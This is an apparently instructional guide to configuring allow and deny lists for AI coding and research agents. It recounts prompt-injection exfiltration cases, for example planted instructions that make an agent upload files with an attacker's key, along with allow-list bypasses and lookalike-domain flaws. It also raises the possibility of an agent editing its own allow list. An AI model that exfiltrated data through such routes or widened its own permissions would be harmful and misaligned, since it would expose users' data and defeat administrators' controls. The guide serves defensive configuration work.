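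In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack using a document that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork used the key to upload the user's files, and the proxy permitted the request because the destination was on the allow list. The weakness predated Cowork. In 2025, *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, had pointed out the same host in the default allow list for Claude's code-running tool, under a setting called "Package managers only".

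Anthropic could not remove the entry without breaking the product, so it placed a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes a request to the API only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine. It rejects any other key and blocks headers that would make the server fetch an outside address. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

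Marlow's code host has the same weakness. A narrow credential stops the coding agent from deleting Marlow's repositories, but a planted instruction could supply a stranger's credential and have the agent upload code to the stranger's account. A list of allowed hosts can't prevent this, so Marlow needs a proxy or gateway that accepts only the credential Marlow issued.

#### An earlier study of allow lists on the web

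Websites had trouble with such lists long before agents used them. They adopted one kind, Content Security Policy, mainly to defend against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code. In 2016, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, analysed the policies on 1,680,867 hosts from a Google search index of about 100 billion pages. It found ways around 94.72 per cent of the distinct policies.

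Not all of these failures came from allow lists. In a summary of a later talk at the HITB security conference, the researchers reported that an attacker could bypass 75.81 per cent of policies because of their allow lists. They recommended marking each approved script with a one-time code or a fingerprint of its contents, and Google adopted this approach for Gmail and other products. Their figures concern scripts in web pages and do not measure how often an agent's allow list fails, but they do show that many site owners approved hosts without realising what an attacker could do there.

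### Ready-made lists

Vendors offer ready-made lists so that administrators do not have to find every package host themselves. One is "Common dependencies", the preset for Codex in the cloud. Many of its 71 domains belong to package registries or Linux distributions, but the list also includes `github.com`, `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `azure.com`, which offer far more than software packages. OpenAI updates the list as developers' tools change.

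PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates this preset as high risk. Its main example is `azure.com`, a Microsoft cloud domain under which any customer can create an address. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated a leak from Codex this way, and PromptArmor considered the attack still workable in May 2026. It adds that attackers know many organisations use the preset, so they can prepare an attack without studying a particular victim.

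The criticism of `azure.com` is convincing because anyone can check both the entry and how Azure assigns addresses. However, PromptArmor doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed, and its rating applies to the list as a whole. The setting that limits Codex to read requests reduces some of the risk. For example, it should stop the agent from publishing a package, but an attacker's server under `azure.com` could still collect data from the URL of a read request.

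PromptArmor recommends leaving internet access off or, if the agent needs it, starting from an empty list and creating a separate environment with its own list for each use. If Marlow writes its software in JavaScript and Python, a few package domains from the preset may be enough. Marlow can choose candidate domains from the preset, but should apply the test to each one.

GitHub's recommended allow list for its Copilot cloud agent is on by default. It covers package hosts for common operating systems and programming languages, registries of containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run), certificate authorities, and the hosts a browser-testing tool downloads browsers from. These categories fit a build's needs better than `google.com` does. But outsiders can publish on some of the registries, so PromptArmor's warning about npm applies here too. An organisation's owners can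 turn the list off for all repositories, but the firewall always permits the hosts Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub.

Some default allow lists contain mistakes. In November 2025, Willison reported that the default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The list for Salesforce's AI product included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers were able to buy it.

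### Research on the open web

An allow list of hosts does not suit the research agent, so Marlow can instead control how the agent obtains pages or check the full address of each page.

#### Cached search

A search tool can answer from copies of pages that the search provider has already collected. The agent then reads a page without sending a request to the site's owner, so an instruction planted in the page cannot make the agent leak data through that request. The search provider still receives the query, and the copy may be out of date. The copy may also contain the planted instruction, which could lead the agent to misuse another tool.

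An administrator who manages Codex on employees' computers can permit live search, cached search, both or neither. PromptArmor suggests cached search alone for organisations that want to balance usefulness against risk, and no search for those that put security first. Cached search would suit much of Marlow's market research, but not a question about today's prices.

#### Checking whether an address is already public

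OpenAI uses a different method when ChatGPT fetches live pages. It is concerned that an attacker may cause the model to add private data to a web address, and that the site's owner can then read the data in the server's log. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against a record of public addresses. A separate crawler, which collects web pages as a search engine does, builds this record without access to users' conversations or accounts. The agent can automatically load any address in the record, because an address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. For any other address, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for confirmation.

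OpenAI uses the check in ordinary chat, in its browser Atlas, and in Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources to write a report. One drawback is that users must confirm links to some legitimate pages. For example, if a website's owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue the site, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to it.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes may still contain false information or planted instructions. Small leaks also remain possible, because a site's owner can learn something from which of the site's known pages the agent visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The post suggests storing pages for a few minutes, or refusing repeated visits to the same address in one session,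 so an attacker would learn less. It also warns that the check protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude follows a simpler rule that doesn't require a record of the whole web. It accepts an address only if the user typed it or the search tool returned it, so the model cannot fetch an address it made up. The tool previously also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. A researcher used this exception to build a site where Claude's choice of links could reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had removed the exception.

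An administrator also needs to find out whether the organisation's own list applies to search. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Claude Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass Cowork's network controls. PromptArmor says that since 29 May 2026 administrators have been able to apply Cowork's allow list to the hosts it fetches when it processes search results. Applying the list helps an agent that needs only a known set of sources, but it would block most of the pages Marlow's research agent needs.

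Marlow can make cached search the research agent's default and permit live fetching only through a tool that checks the full address. Neither method removes instructions planted in the pages, so the agent still should not have access to private data.

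## Writing entries that match the right host or server

Marlow has decided that its coding agent may use the code host's API. An administrator now has to write that decision as an entry that software can compare with a request. A badly written entry may block the API or permit hosts that nobody reviewed.

### What an entry can identify

An entry identifies a system by one or more features. For each feature, Marlow should ask who could make it refer to a different system after the review.

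| Identifier | Example | Who can change what it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | `api.codehost.example` | The domain's owner, who decides which machine answers and what it offers |
| URL with a path | `https://codehost.example/marlow/` | The host's operator, who decides what the path returns |
| Scheme and port | `https`, port 443 | The host's operator, who decides which service answers there |
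| Local command with its arguments | `npx -y issue-server` | The package's publisher, and anyone who can edit the program's files or environment |
| Display name | `codehost` | The user who adds the server, or the vendor of a hosted connector |
| Tool name | `read_issue` | The MCP server's developer, who can attach the name to a different function |

Marlow reviewed the remote parties before writing any entries because they have some control over almost everything in the table. The developer and the agent have much less control. Neither can make a stranger's server answer at `https://mcp.codehost.example`, as long as the DNS and TLS checks on the connection work. But a developer can give a stranger's server any display name. A tool name by itself doesn't reliably identify a server either, since any MCP server can offer a tool called `read_issue`, so Marlow should combine a rule about a tool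 with one that identifies the server.

### Why a display name is not enough

In Claude Code, the developer who adds a server chooses its display name. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* warns that an entry based on this name is "not a security control" on either list. GitHub used the same words in August 2026 when it announced MCP lists for Copilot, explaining that users can rename servers. A developer at Marlow could add an unreviewed server as `codehost` to pass the allow list, or rename a forbidden server to avoid the deny list.

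An entry that matches by name can also stop matching by accident. Claude Code takes the name of a hosted connector from Claude's website, where it can change, and adds a number if two connectors have the same name. A deny entry for the old name would then have no effect, so Anthropic recommends a URL entry for a block that must still apply after a name changes.

Once the allow list contains a URL entry, Claude Code ignores names for remote servers and requires each one to match a URL. Likewise, a command entry means every local server must match a command, whatever its name. This can mislead an administrator who mixes names with URLs or commands. Suppose Marlow lists the name `codehost` and one exact local command. Local servers now have to match the command, but a remote server at any address can still load if a developer calls it `codehost`. Adding one URL entry prevents this.

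According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enables an MCP server only if both its name and its command or URL match an approved entry. Cline's *MCP Server Controls* describes an allow list for local servers that checks only the name in the user's configuration. That list helps cooperative developers stay with reviewed servers, but a developer can still run an unreviewed server by giving it an approved name.

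### Registry matching and managed settings

A registry is an organisation's catalogue of approved agents, MCP servers and endpoints. GitHub first tried to restrict Copilot's MCP servers by checking them against a registry. In September, GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) acknowledged that the check identified local servers only by their IDs. GitHub planned to add checks of command paths, arguments and environment variables in October. In November, however, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) still described a check of local servers by name alone. It advised enterprises with strict security requirements to list only remote servers in the registry, because the check also compared remote servers' URLs.

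GitHub now recommends managed settings, which can match a URL or a full command, instead of registry matching. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* calls registry matching less secure because it relies on a name or ID, and users can bypass it by editing their configuration files. Registry matching is still in preview, and GitHub is not prioritising its development.

The weakness is in how GitHub matches servers, and a registry can support a stricter check. Amp, another coding agent, reads the command that starts a local server to work out which software package it would run. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, Amp compares the package's name and type with the registry and blocks commands that would fetch the package from somewhere else. Approval covers every version of the package, so a harmful update would still pass.

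Marlow can therefore keep a registry to help developers find servers, and use managed settings to decide which ones may run. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes this arrangement for VS Code. Since version 1.145, the editor has blocked a server that is in the registry but not on the managed allow list. It permits a server that is on the list but not in the registry, unless another rule blocks it. This applies to servers the editor manages, but not to those of its separate agent process.

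### The same pattern in different products

Suppose Marlow writes entries for the code host's main domain, `codehost.example`. The table compares the syntax for Codex, the GitHub Copilot cloud agent's firewall, and Claude Code. The Codex and Copilot entries control network destinations, while the Claude Code entries control which remote MCP servers may load. All the addresses use HTTPS.

| Product and entry | `codehost.example` | `api.codehost.example` | `codehost.example:8443` |
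|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: `codehost.example` | Yes | No | Needs a test |
| Codex: `*.codehost.example` | No | Yes | No |
| Codex: `**.codehost.example` | Yes | Yes | Needs a test |
| GitHub firewall: `codehost.example` | Yes | Yes | Needs a test |
| Claude Code: `https://codehost.example/*` | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Code: `https://codehost.example:*/*` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Code: `https://*.codehost.example/*` | No | Yes | No |

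The Codex rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* match host names and do not mention ports. GitHub's rules for domain entries do not mention ports either, so an administrator who wants to restrict ports has to test both. In Claude Code, a fully written host without a port covers only the scheme's default port, 443 for HTTPS and 80 for HTTP. If the host contains an asterisk, the entry covers every port, so the last entry in the table would also permit an MCP server at `api.codehost.example:8443`.

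Marlow can narrow an entry in GitHub's firewall by writing a full URL. `https://codehost.example/marlow/` permits only HTTPS requests to that path on that host and anything below it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a URL pattern with no path allows every path on the host.

The same wildcard pattern can match different hosts in different products. In Docker, `**.codehost.example` covers subdomains at any depth but not `codehost.example` itself, while the same entry in Codex includes that domain. Docker's `*.codehost.example` covers only one level of subdomain. In GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a permission rule for `*.codehost.example` includes `codehost.example`, but the same pattern in Codex does not. The syntax also varies among GitHub's own products.

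A list copied from one product to another can therefore change meaning without causing an error. If Marlow copies `codehost.example` from Codex to GitHub's firewall, the agent gains access to every subdomain, including any where the code host publishes customers' pages. Copying the entry in the other direction cuts off `api.codehost.example`. Marlow should record the intended scope of each entry in plain words, such as "this host only, HTTPS, standard port", and write the pattern separately for each product.

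On a deny list, the dangerous mistake is writing a pattern that is too narrow. If Marlow denies `https://staging.example.com/*` in Claude Code, the entry does not block an MCP server on port 8443 of the same host. To block the host on every port and over any scheme, Marlow has to write `*://staging.example.com:*/*`. In Codex, a deny rule for `*.staging.example.com` does not cover `staging.example.com` itself, which remains subject to the other rules. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents as automated jobs, avoid this problem because blocking a domain also blocks all its subdomains, just as allowing a domain allows them, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

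### Different spellings of the same address

The same address can be written in several ways, so software should convert both the list entry and the requested address to a standard form before comparing them. This step is called normalisation. Without it, an attacker could get past a deny list by writing a forbidden host in a form that doesn't match its entry.

Host names are not case-sensitive, and a complete name may end in a dot, so `API.codehost.example.` and `api.codehost.example` are the same host. Claude Code and GitHub's MCP lists both account for this. Paths in Claude Code are case-sensitive, however, so an entry for `/mcp` does not match `/MCP`.

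GitHub also removes a port number if it is the default for the scheme, decodes percent-encoded characters in the host name, and converts non-ASCII names to their standard ASCII form. It drops the part of a URL after `#`, which only marks a place within a page.

#### Wildcards inside a name

An asterisk at the start of a host name matches the subdomains of one known domain, but an asterisk in the middle or at the end can match domains that belong to strangers. If Marlow wrote `mcp.*.example` to cover the code host and the chat service, anyone who registered another name ending in `.example` could create a matching host. Claude Code accepts an asterisk anywhere in a URL pattern, so Marlow has to avoid such entries itself.

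Agent Assembly, a project that includes an outbound proxy for agents' tools, keeps its syntax deliberately simple. An entry can be an exact host, a fixed domain with an asterisk for everything before it, or a single asterisk for every host. The project's *Tool Execution Sandbox* says that patterns that look more permissive than they are have often caused mistakes in such rules. Its examples include names that should fail, such as a host that contains an approved name but ends in an attacker's domain.

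A wildcard in the host name also has to stop where the host name ends. If software compared the pattern `https://*.codehost.example/*` with the address `https://stranger.example/x.codehost.example/` as plain text, the first asterisk could match `stranger.example/x`, and an allow list would accept the stranger's host. GitHub prevents this by not letting a host wildcard extend past the slash into the path.

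One such error occurred in a released version of Claude Code. According to GitLab's advisory database, the flaw, CVE-2026-24052, meant that an attacker's lookalike domain could pass the host name check. The agent might then have sent requests to that domain without the user's consent. Anthropic corrected the check and delivered the fix through automatic updates.

#### Environment variables

Some products let an entry contain an environment variable, a named value that the operating system supplies to a program. Claude Code, for example, replaces `${HOME}` with the user's home directory before it compares a command or URL. It replaces variables in both the policy entry and the server's configuration, but takes their values from different sources. It fills in an allow entry from the environment in which it started and from managed settings, so a project's settings file cannot change what the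 entry means.

The developer can still affect that starting environment. If a variable would change which scheme, host or paths a URL entry covers, Claude Code ignores the entry on an allow list but keeps applying it on a deny list. Anthropic still advises administrators to write literal URLs and commands in entries they rely on for enforcement. VS Code checks commands and URLs again after filling in any variables in the server's own configuration.

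### Matching a local command

A local MCP server has no URL, so Claude Code and GitHub's managed settings identify it by the command that starts it. The command and every argument must match, in order. If Marlow approves `npx -y issue-server`, the same command without `-y` or with an extra option won't match. Marlow may need several entries for one server, because developers on Windows sometimes have to start it through the command prompt with `cmd /c`, as in one of GitHub's examples.

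An exact match shows only that the command's text is the same. Claude Code does not compare the environment values in the server's configuration, and Anthropic notes that some of these values change what `node` loads when it starts. A developer could therefore run other code under an approved command. Marlow can prevent this by defining the server in the managed file `managed-mcp.json`, where the administrator also sets the environment. Amp instead blocks servers that set any of several risky variables, including `PATH`, which tells the system where to look for programs.

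The program's contents can change too. An entry for `node server.js` does not specify what is in `server.js`, and the agent may be able to edit that file. It is safer to approve a full path in a folder that only administrators can change. If the command downloads a package, the entry should name a fixed version. GitHub's example policy contains `@playwright/mcp@latest`, which lets the package's publisher decide what runs next time.

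OpenAI's example for Codex identifies a local server by its command, without any arguments. An administrator should test whether Codex also checks the arguments. If it does not, an entry for a general launcher such as `npx` could allow any package the launcher can download, as long as the server has an approved name.

Exact matching is much less useful on a deny list, because a small change to the command avoids a match. GitHub's example denies a file server when someone starts it with access to the whole disk. The rule would not match if they left out `-y`. Rules that deny commands should therefore only supplement an allow list.

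### Empty lists and missing lists

An administrator can leave a list out of the configuration or include it with no entries. Many products treat these two cases differently, and the meaning of an empty list varies among them.

| List | If the setting is missing | If the list is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: allowed MCP servers | Every server may load | Only built-in servers and the organisation's own may load |
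| GitHub managed settings: allowed MCP servers | Every server may run | Only built-in default servers may run |
| Codex: approved MCP servers | This list restricts nothing | No MCP server may run |
| Cline: allowed local MCP servers | This list restricts nothing | This list restricts nothing |
| Agent Assembly: permitted hosts | This list restricts nothing | This list restricts nothing |

An empty `allowedMcpServers` list blocks nearly everything in Claude Code and GitHub, where deny lists still apply. In Cline, an empty `allowedMCPServers` list removes the restriction. The names differ only in capitalization, so an administrator could easily assume that the settings work alike.

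A missing list can also have different effects within the same product. Codex doesn't restrict MCP servers if the list of approved servers is missing, but it blocks all outside destinations if the list of domains is missing and the administrator has turned on its network proxy. If the proxy is off and network access is on, the agent can connect to any host.

Marlow might generate its lists from a registry with a script. If the script failed and produced an empty list, Claude Code would stop loading most MCP servers, while Cline would start accepting any local server. The script should not publish an empty list unless an administrator has requested one. In VS Code, an explicit empty list blocks all servers, but deleting the setting restores whatever access rules applied before, so deleting it is not a safe way to block everything.

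Software can also mishandle an empty list. In December 2025, Anthropic reported in an advisory that its sandbox runtime did not properly enforce the network restriction if the policy contained no allowed domains (reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479*, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the runtime treated an instruction to block all outbound traffic as permission for everything. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

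INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low official severity score of 1.8 out of 10. However, it affected the administrators who had asked for the strictest setting, and their configuration files would have looked correct. They could have found the flaw by trying to reach any outside address.

### Test addresses for a new entry

Marlow should test each new entry in every product that enforces it. Microsoft advises administrators to try both an approved task and a harmless one that the policy should block, and to check what ran instead of relying on the agent's response. The log should show that the policy refused the request, because a connection can also fail when the host does not exist. For the lookalike tests, Marlow can use a domain it owns, here `marlow-test.example`, so that a faulty entry does not let requests reach a stranger's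 server.

The first ten tests below check an entry that should permit only HTTPS requests to `api.codehost.example`, on the standard port and under the path `/v2/`. The last four check entries that identify an MCP server. For a deny entry, Marlow should use the same variations to look for addresses that the entry should block but doesn't.

| Test | What to try | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended address | `https://api.codehost.example/v2/issues` | Permit |
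| Capitals and a final dot | `https://API.codehost.example./v2/issues` | Permit |
| Main domain | `https://codehost.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Neighbouring subdomain | `https://pages.codehost.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Deeper subdomain | `https://test.api.codehost.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Approved name inside another domain | `https://api.codehost.example.marlow-test.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
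| Approved name in the path | `https://marlow-test.example/api.codehost.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Different port | `https://api.codehost.example:8443/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Different scheme | `http://api.codehost.example/v2/issues` | Refuse |
| Different path | `https://api.codehost.example/v1/issues` | Refuse, if the product can check paths |
| Approved display name, different server | A server called `codehost` at `https://marlow-test.example/mcp` | Refuse |
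| Approved command with an extra argument | `npx -y issue-server --test` | Refuse |
| Approved command with a changed environment | The exact command with a harmless test value for `NODE_OPTIONS` | Refuse, or define the server in a managed file |
| Empty allow list | Any unapproved server or outside host, on a test machine | Refuse, unless the product treats an empty list as no restriction |

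## Combining organisation, team and user lists

Marlow's security team keeps a central list for the coding agent. The team that builds the company's phone app wants access to hosts that nobody else needs, and any developer can add entries to a settings file on a laptop. Even if every entry is correct, what the agent may contact depends on how the software combines the lists.

### Three rules for combining lists

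Let C, T and U be the sets of hosts that match the central, team and user allow lists. Let D be the set of hosts that match a deny list at any level. The set of permitted hosts, P, is then one of these:

```
Union:          P = (C ∪ T ∪ U) − D
Intersection:   P = (C ∩ T ∩ U) − D
Locked list:    P = C − D
```

Under union, a host must match at least one allow list, while under intersection it must match all of them. With a locked list, team and user allow lists have no effect. All three rules remove the denied hosts, D, last, so no allow entry can restore one. In the example below, a level without an allow list is left out of the formula and restricts nothing.

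The formulas also show who can open a new route. Under union, anyone who can edit any of the lists can enlarge P. Under intersection, adding a list can only shrink P. With a locked list, only the people who control C can enlarge P.

### A worked example

Marlow's central list permits six hosts. The phone team's list permits three, one of which is also on the central list. One developer has no allow list but denies the chat service because they don't want the agent to post progress notes. Only the central list permits that service.

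| Host | Allowed by | Union | Locked list | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api.codehost.example` | Central | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| `mcp.codehost.example` | Central | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| `docs.library.example` | Central | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| `model.example` (the model provider) | Central | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| `mcp.chat.example` | Central, but the user denies it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
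| `packages.marlow.example` | Central and team | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| `maps.example` | Team | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| `testphones.example` | Team | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Hosts permitted** | | **7** | **5** | **1** |

Taking the union of the allow lists lets the phone team start work immediately, but the security team has never reviewed two of the seven hosts. If the union also includes user lists, an agent with an unrestricted shell might itself add a host to the user's list.

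With the locked list, the security team has to approve every permitted host, so the phone team must ask for its two hosts and wait. If the security team adds them to the central list, every other team's agents can reach them too, so a locked list tends to grow beyond what any single team needs.

Intersection permits the fewest hosts, but here it stops the agent from working because the agent can no longer reach its model provider. The phone team listed only its additions, so under intersection it would also have to list every central host it wanted to keep. Intersection suits a team that wants to narrow the central list, for example because it handles payment data.

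### Systems in which a lower level can add entries

By default, Claude Code merges the MCP server allow and deny lists from every level. It blocks any server that matches a deny entry and checks the rest against the merged allow list. A developer can therefore approve a new server by editing a personal settings file.

An administrator can set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true in managed settings to make Claude Code ignore every allow list except the managed one. Deny entries from all levels still apply, so developers can block a server for themselves but cannot unblock one. This is usually harmless, but a developer can also block a server that the company provides for security scanning.

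The lock and the list are separate settings. According to Anthropic, if an administrator turns on the lock but no managed source contains an allow list, every server that passes the deny check loads, unless the application that started Claude Code supplies a list. A similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, locks only the permission rules, not the MCP allow list.

Codex combines lists of network domains in much the same way. A change note from OpenAI describes the managed domains as a baseline to which users can add their own, so an administrator can approve common hosts in advance. If `managed_allowed_domains_only` is set, Codex refuses any domain outside the managed list without asking the user. The sample of OpenAI's own configuration in *Running Codex safely* allows a Microsoft sign-in host and OpenAI's subdomains, denies the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and does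 not set `managed_allowed_domains_only`.

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, deny entries override allow entries. Codex blocks every domain when none is allowed, so turning on the exclusive option without listing any domains should block everything. In Claude Code, turning on the MCP lock without listing any servers instead permits every server that nobody has denied.

The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also uses union. A repository's administrators can add to the organisation's entries but cannot delete them. Before GitHub introduced organisation-wide settings, repository administrators alone managed the firewall, and GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* explains that the permissive defaults preserve that arrangement. GitHub documents only allow lists for this firewall, so an organisation owner who objects to one repository's entry cannot block it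 with a central deny entry. The owner would have to either ask the repository's administrators to remove it or forbid custom entries in every repository.

### Systems in which a lower level can only tighten

GitHub uses the opposite rule for MCP servers. If several sources of settings contain an allow list, every list must permit a server, and a deny entry in any source blocks it. A team can add an entry at a lower level to open a host in the firewall, but not to allow an MCP server that the central list doesn't permit.

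GitHub's permission rules for shell commands, files and domains also use the intersection of the allow lists. GitHub blocks an MCP server that is not on the combined list, but it normally asks the user to approve an unlisted command or domain. An administrator who wants to refuse these outright has to write a deny rule.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a feature in beta, applies a similar principle to individual tools. Each tool has one of three modes: always allow, always ask, or always deny. The owner of a top-level group sets a tool's mode for all the projects in the group. A project's maintainer or owner can keep that mode or choose a stricter one. For example, if the group requires approval for a tool that deletes files, a project can ban the tool but cannot let it run without approval.

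The documentation is less clear about tools that nobody has configured. In its table of defaults, tools that write or delete require approval, but according to the text, a tool with no rule at any level is always allowed. Until an administrator has tested which default applies, it is safer to set the mode of each dangerous tool explicitly.

### Allow rules that only skip an approval

Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes three levels of rules for Azure SRE Agent, the company's agent for operating cloud systems. Administrators can set global rules that allow a tool, deny it or require approval for it. An administrator or the author of a custom agent can add allow rules for that agent, and any user can add them for a single conversation. Only global rules can deny a tool, and allow rules at the lower levels cannot override a global denial.

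If no rule matches a tool, the agent falls back on its default behaviour, which may be to run the tool. These allow rules therefore do not form an allow list in the usual sense, and an administrator who wants to stop a tool has to deny it globally.

The software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then rules that require approval, so a user can bypass an administrator's approval rule by allowing the tool in the current conversation. In autonomous mode, approval rules don't make the agent wait for a person.

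GitHub checks deny rules first, then approval rules, and then allow rules. A managed approval rule applies even if the user has allowed the same operation, and each approval is valid only once. This order is better for operations that a person must always review. Microsoft's order suits approval rules that exist mainly to catch mistakes, where users can judge when they no longer need them.

### Several central sources and several teams

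The central level can also have more than one list. Marlow might put one policy in the vendor's console and another in a file on each laptop. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the settings in the others.

An administrator can turn off an allow list by accident. Suppose the file on each laptop contains Marlow's MCP allow list, and an administrator later uses the console to choose a default model. The console ranks above the file, so Claude Code takes its policy from the console and ignores the list in the file. It gives no warning, although its status page shows which source it skipped. If no other allow list applies, developers can then load any server that isn't on a deny list.

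Some settings are exceptions. Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code has read MCP deny entries and the MCP lock from every source that an administrator controls. If the file in this example also contained the lock, its allow list would still apply, because with the lock set, Claude Code uses the allow list from the highest-ranked source that has one. The corresponding lock for network domains instead combines the lists from all these sources.

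An administrator can set Claude Code to merge its sources instead. Anthropic advises doing so only if an administrator controls every source below the highest one, since anyone else who controlled a lower source could add entries to the policy.

Codex takes each setting from the highest-ranked source that contains it, even if the value there is an empty list. VS Code does not merge GitHub's managed settings with its own device policy when both cover the same control, so Microsoft recommends managing each control in one place where possible.

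People who belong to several teams create a similar problem. For example, a Marlow developer might work for both the phone team and the payments team, which has the stricter list.

- In Codex, the first matching group's policy applies, and later groups do not fill in what it leaves out. Marlow would have to put the payments team first.
- In GitHub's managed settings, the least restrictive value applies to each setting that teams may change, according to GitHub's *Enterprise team specialization for managed settings* (2026). The developer would get the phone team's wider access, even while working on payments.
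- In Claude Code, several teams can each maintain a file in the same managed folder. The software combines their lists and removes duplicates, so an allow entry from either file counts.

GitHub's general Copilot policies also depend on where a person's licence comes from. If several organisations in one enterprise set the same policy differently, the least restrictive setting usually applies. If the licences come from different enterprises, GitHub says the most restrictive setting almost always applies.

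Only the Codex rule lets Marlow choose which team's policy takes priority. Under the other two rules, Marlow should put a restriction that protects payment data in a setting that teams cannot change, or use separate accounts or machines for payments work.

### Five patterns for MCP servers

An organisation can give its developers more or less freedom to choose MCP servers. Claude Code supports five main patterns, and the table gives the setting for each.

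| Pattern | What developers can do | Setting in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Use the servers the organisation defines, and add no others | `managed-mcp.json` |
| Provided servers | Use the organisation's servers alongside their own | `managedMcpServers` |
| Locked allow list | Add any server on the central list | `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
| Allow list that users can widen | Add any listed server, and extend the list themselves | `allowedMcpServers` without the lock |
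| Deny list alone | Add any server that the list doesn't name | `deniedMcpServers` |

A fixed set gives the organisation the most control because it defines each server as well as approving it. It also suppresses the connectors that Claude Code fetches from a developer's Claude account, unless an administrator permits them. However, a developer who needs a different server has to wait for a new file.

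Providing servers is a convenience and restricts nothing by itself. To restrict the servers developers add, an organisation also needs an allow list or a deny list. Developers can turn off a provided server for themselves, but they cannot edit or remove it. The setting accepts only remote servers with HTTPS addresses, so it cannot make a developer's machine run a program.

A locked allow list approves servers but does not install them. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue that developers can search, so Anthropic suggests listing the approved servers on an internal page, with the commands that add them, or distributing the servers as plugins. Without the lock, an allow list is mainly guidance for developers who choose to follow it. It may help while an organisation is still learning which servers people need, but an auditor should not count it as a control.

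Similarly, Cline says an organisation can provide remote servers and let developers add their own, or it can block local servers and permit only the remote ones it manages.

Marlow's coding agent needs two MCP servers, so a fixed set is practical, and it lets the company control the environment in which the local server starts. If the teams later need many different servers, Marlow could switch to a locked allow list. A deny list can be added to either setup, because Claude Code applies it to the organisation's own servers too. Marlow could use it to block a faulty server without first rewriting the definitions.

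### Servers and calls that skip the check

Every product exempts something from its lists, often because the vendor's own features depend on it. An administrator who reads only the allow list will miss these exemptions.

| What is exempt | Which check it skips | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: servers that the application starting the session registers inside its own process | Both lists | Use that application's controls, such as the connector settings on Claude's website for the desktop app |
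| Claude Code: servers that the organisation defines or provides | Allow list | Add a deny entry or remove the definition |
| Claude Code: built-in servers, such as those for Chrome and code editors | Allow list | Add a deny entry |
| Claude Tag, which works in Slack: the tools that read the thread and post replies | Allow list | Add a deny entry, if the session reads managed settings |
| GitHub Copilot: GitHub's own servers | Deny list | The MCP lists cannot block them |
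| Copilot in the cloud: servers in a repository's custom agent profile | Both lists | GitHub suggests using the firewall |
| Azure SRE Agent: calls that an administrator's hook allows | Global deny rules | Change or remove the hook |

Claude Code doesn't check the organisation's own servers against the allow list unless their definition in `managed-mcp.json` takes its command, arguments, URL or headers from an environment variable. It checks those servers because the variable's value may differ between developers' machines.

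An update can change which servers are exempt from the allow list. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked every server in `managed-mcp.json` against the allow list, so an administrator could define ten servers and use the list to block three. After the update, those three would load without notice unless their definitions used variables. Anthropic advises administrators to add deny entries for servers blocked this way before developers upgrade.

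GitHub says an administrator can prevent the use of MCP servers in custom agent profiles by making sure GitHub's firewall doesn't permit the domains they need to start. Marlow should test this, because the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers themselves. It might still block a download that a server needs, but it is unlikely to stop a server whose program is already in the repository. Marlow should also require a review of any change to an agent profile.

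### Temporary exceptions and who may grant them

Developers sometimes need a host or tool that the lists do not permit. The products offer exceptions that last for one operation, for one conversation, or until someone removes the entry.

The shortest exception is an approval for a single operation. Under a managed approval rule in GitHub's settings, the user must approve the operation each time, even if they have approved it before or are using a mode that skips prompts. The exception is brief, but the user who grants it is also the one who wants the work done.

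Azure SRE Agent has allow rules that last for a single conversation. Microsoft recommends them for giving an on-call engineer a temporary override. Any user can create one, so they suit tools that normally require approval, but a global deny still applies. To override a global deny, an administrator has to create a hook that allows the call, and the system logs every such override. The hook can inspect the call's arguments, so an administrator could permit one particular deletion and still block all others.

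An entry in a settings file stays until somebody removes it, so it is a poor fix for a problem that will last an afternoon. If Marlow has to use one, the entry should record who asked for it, who approved it and when to remove it.

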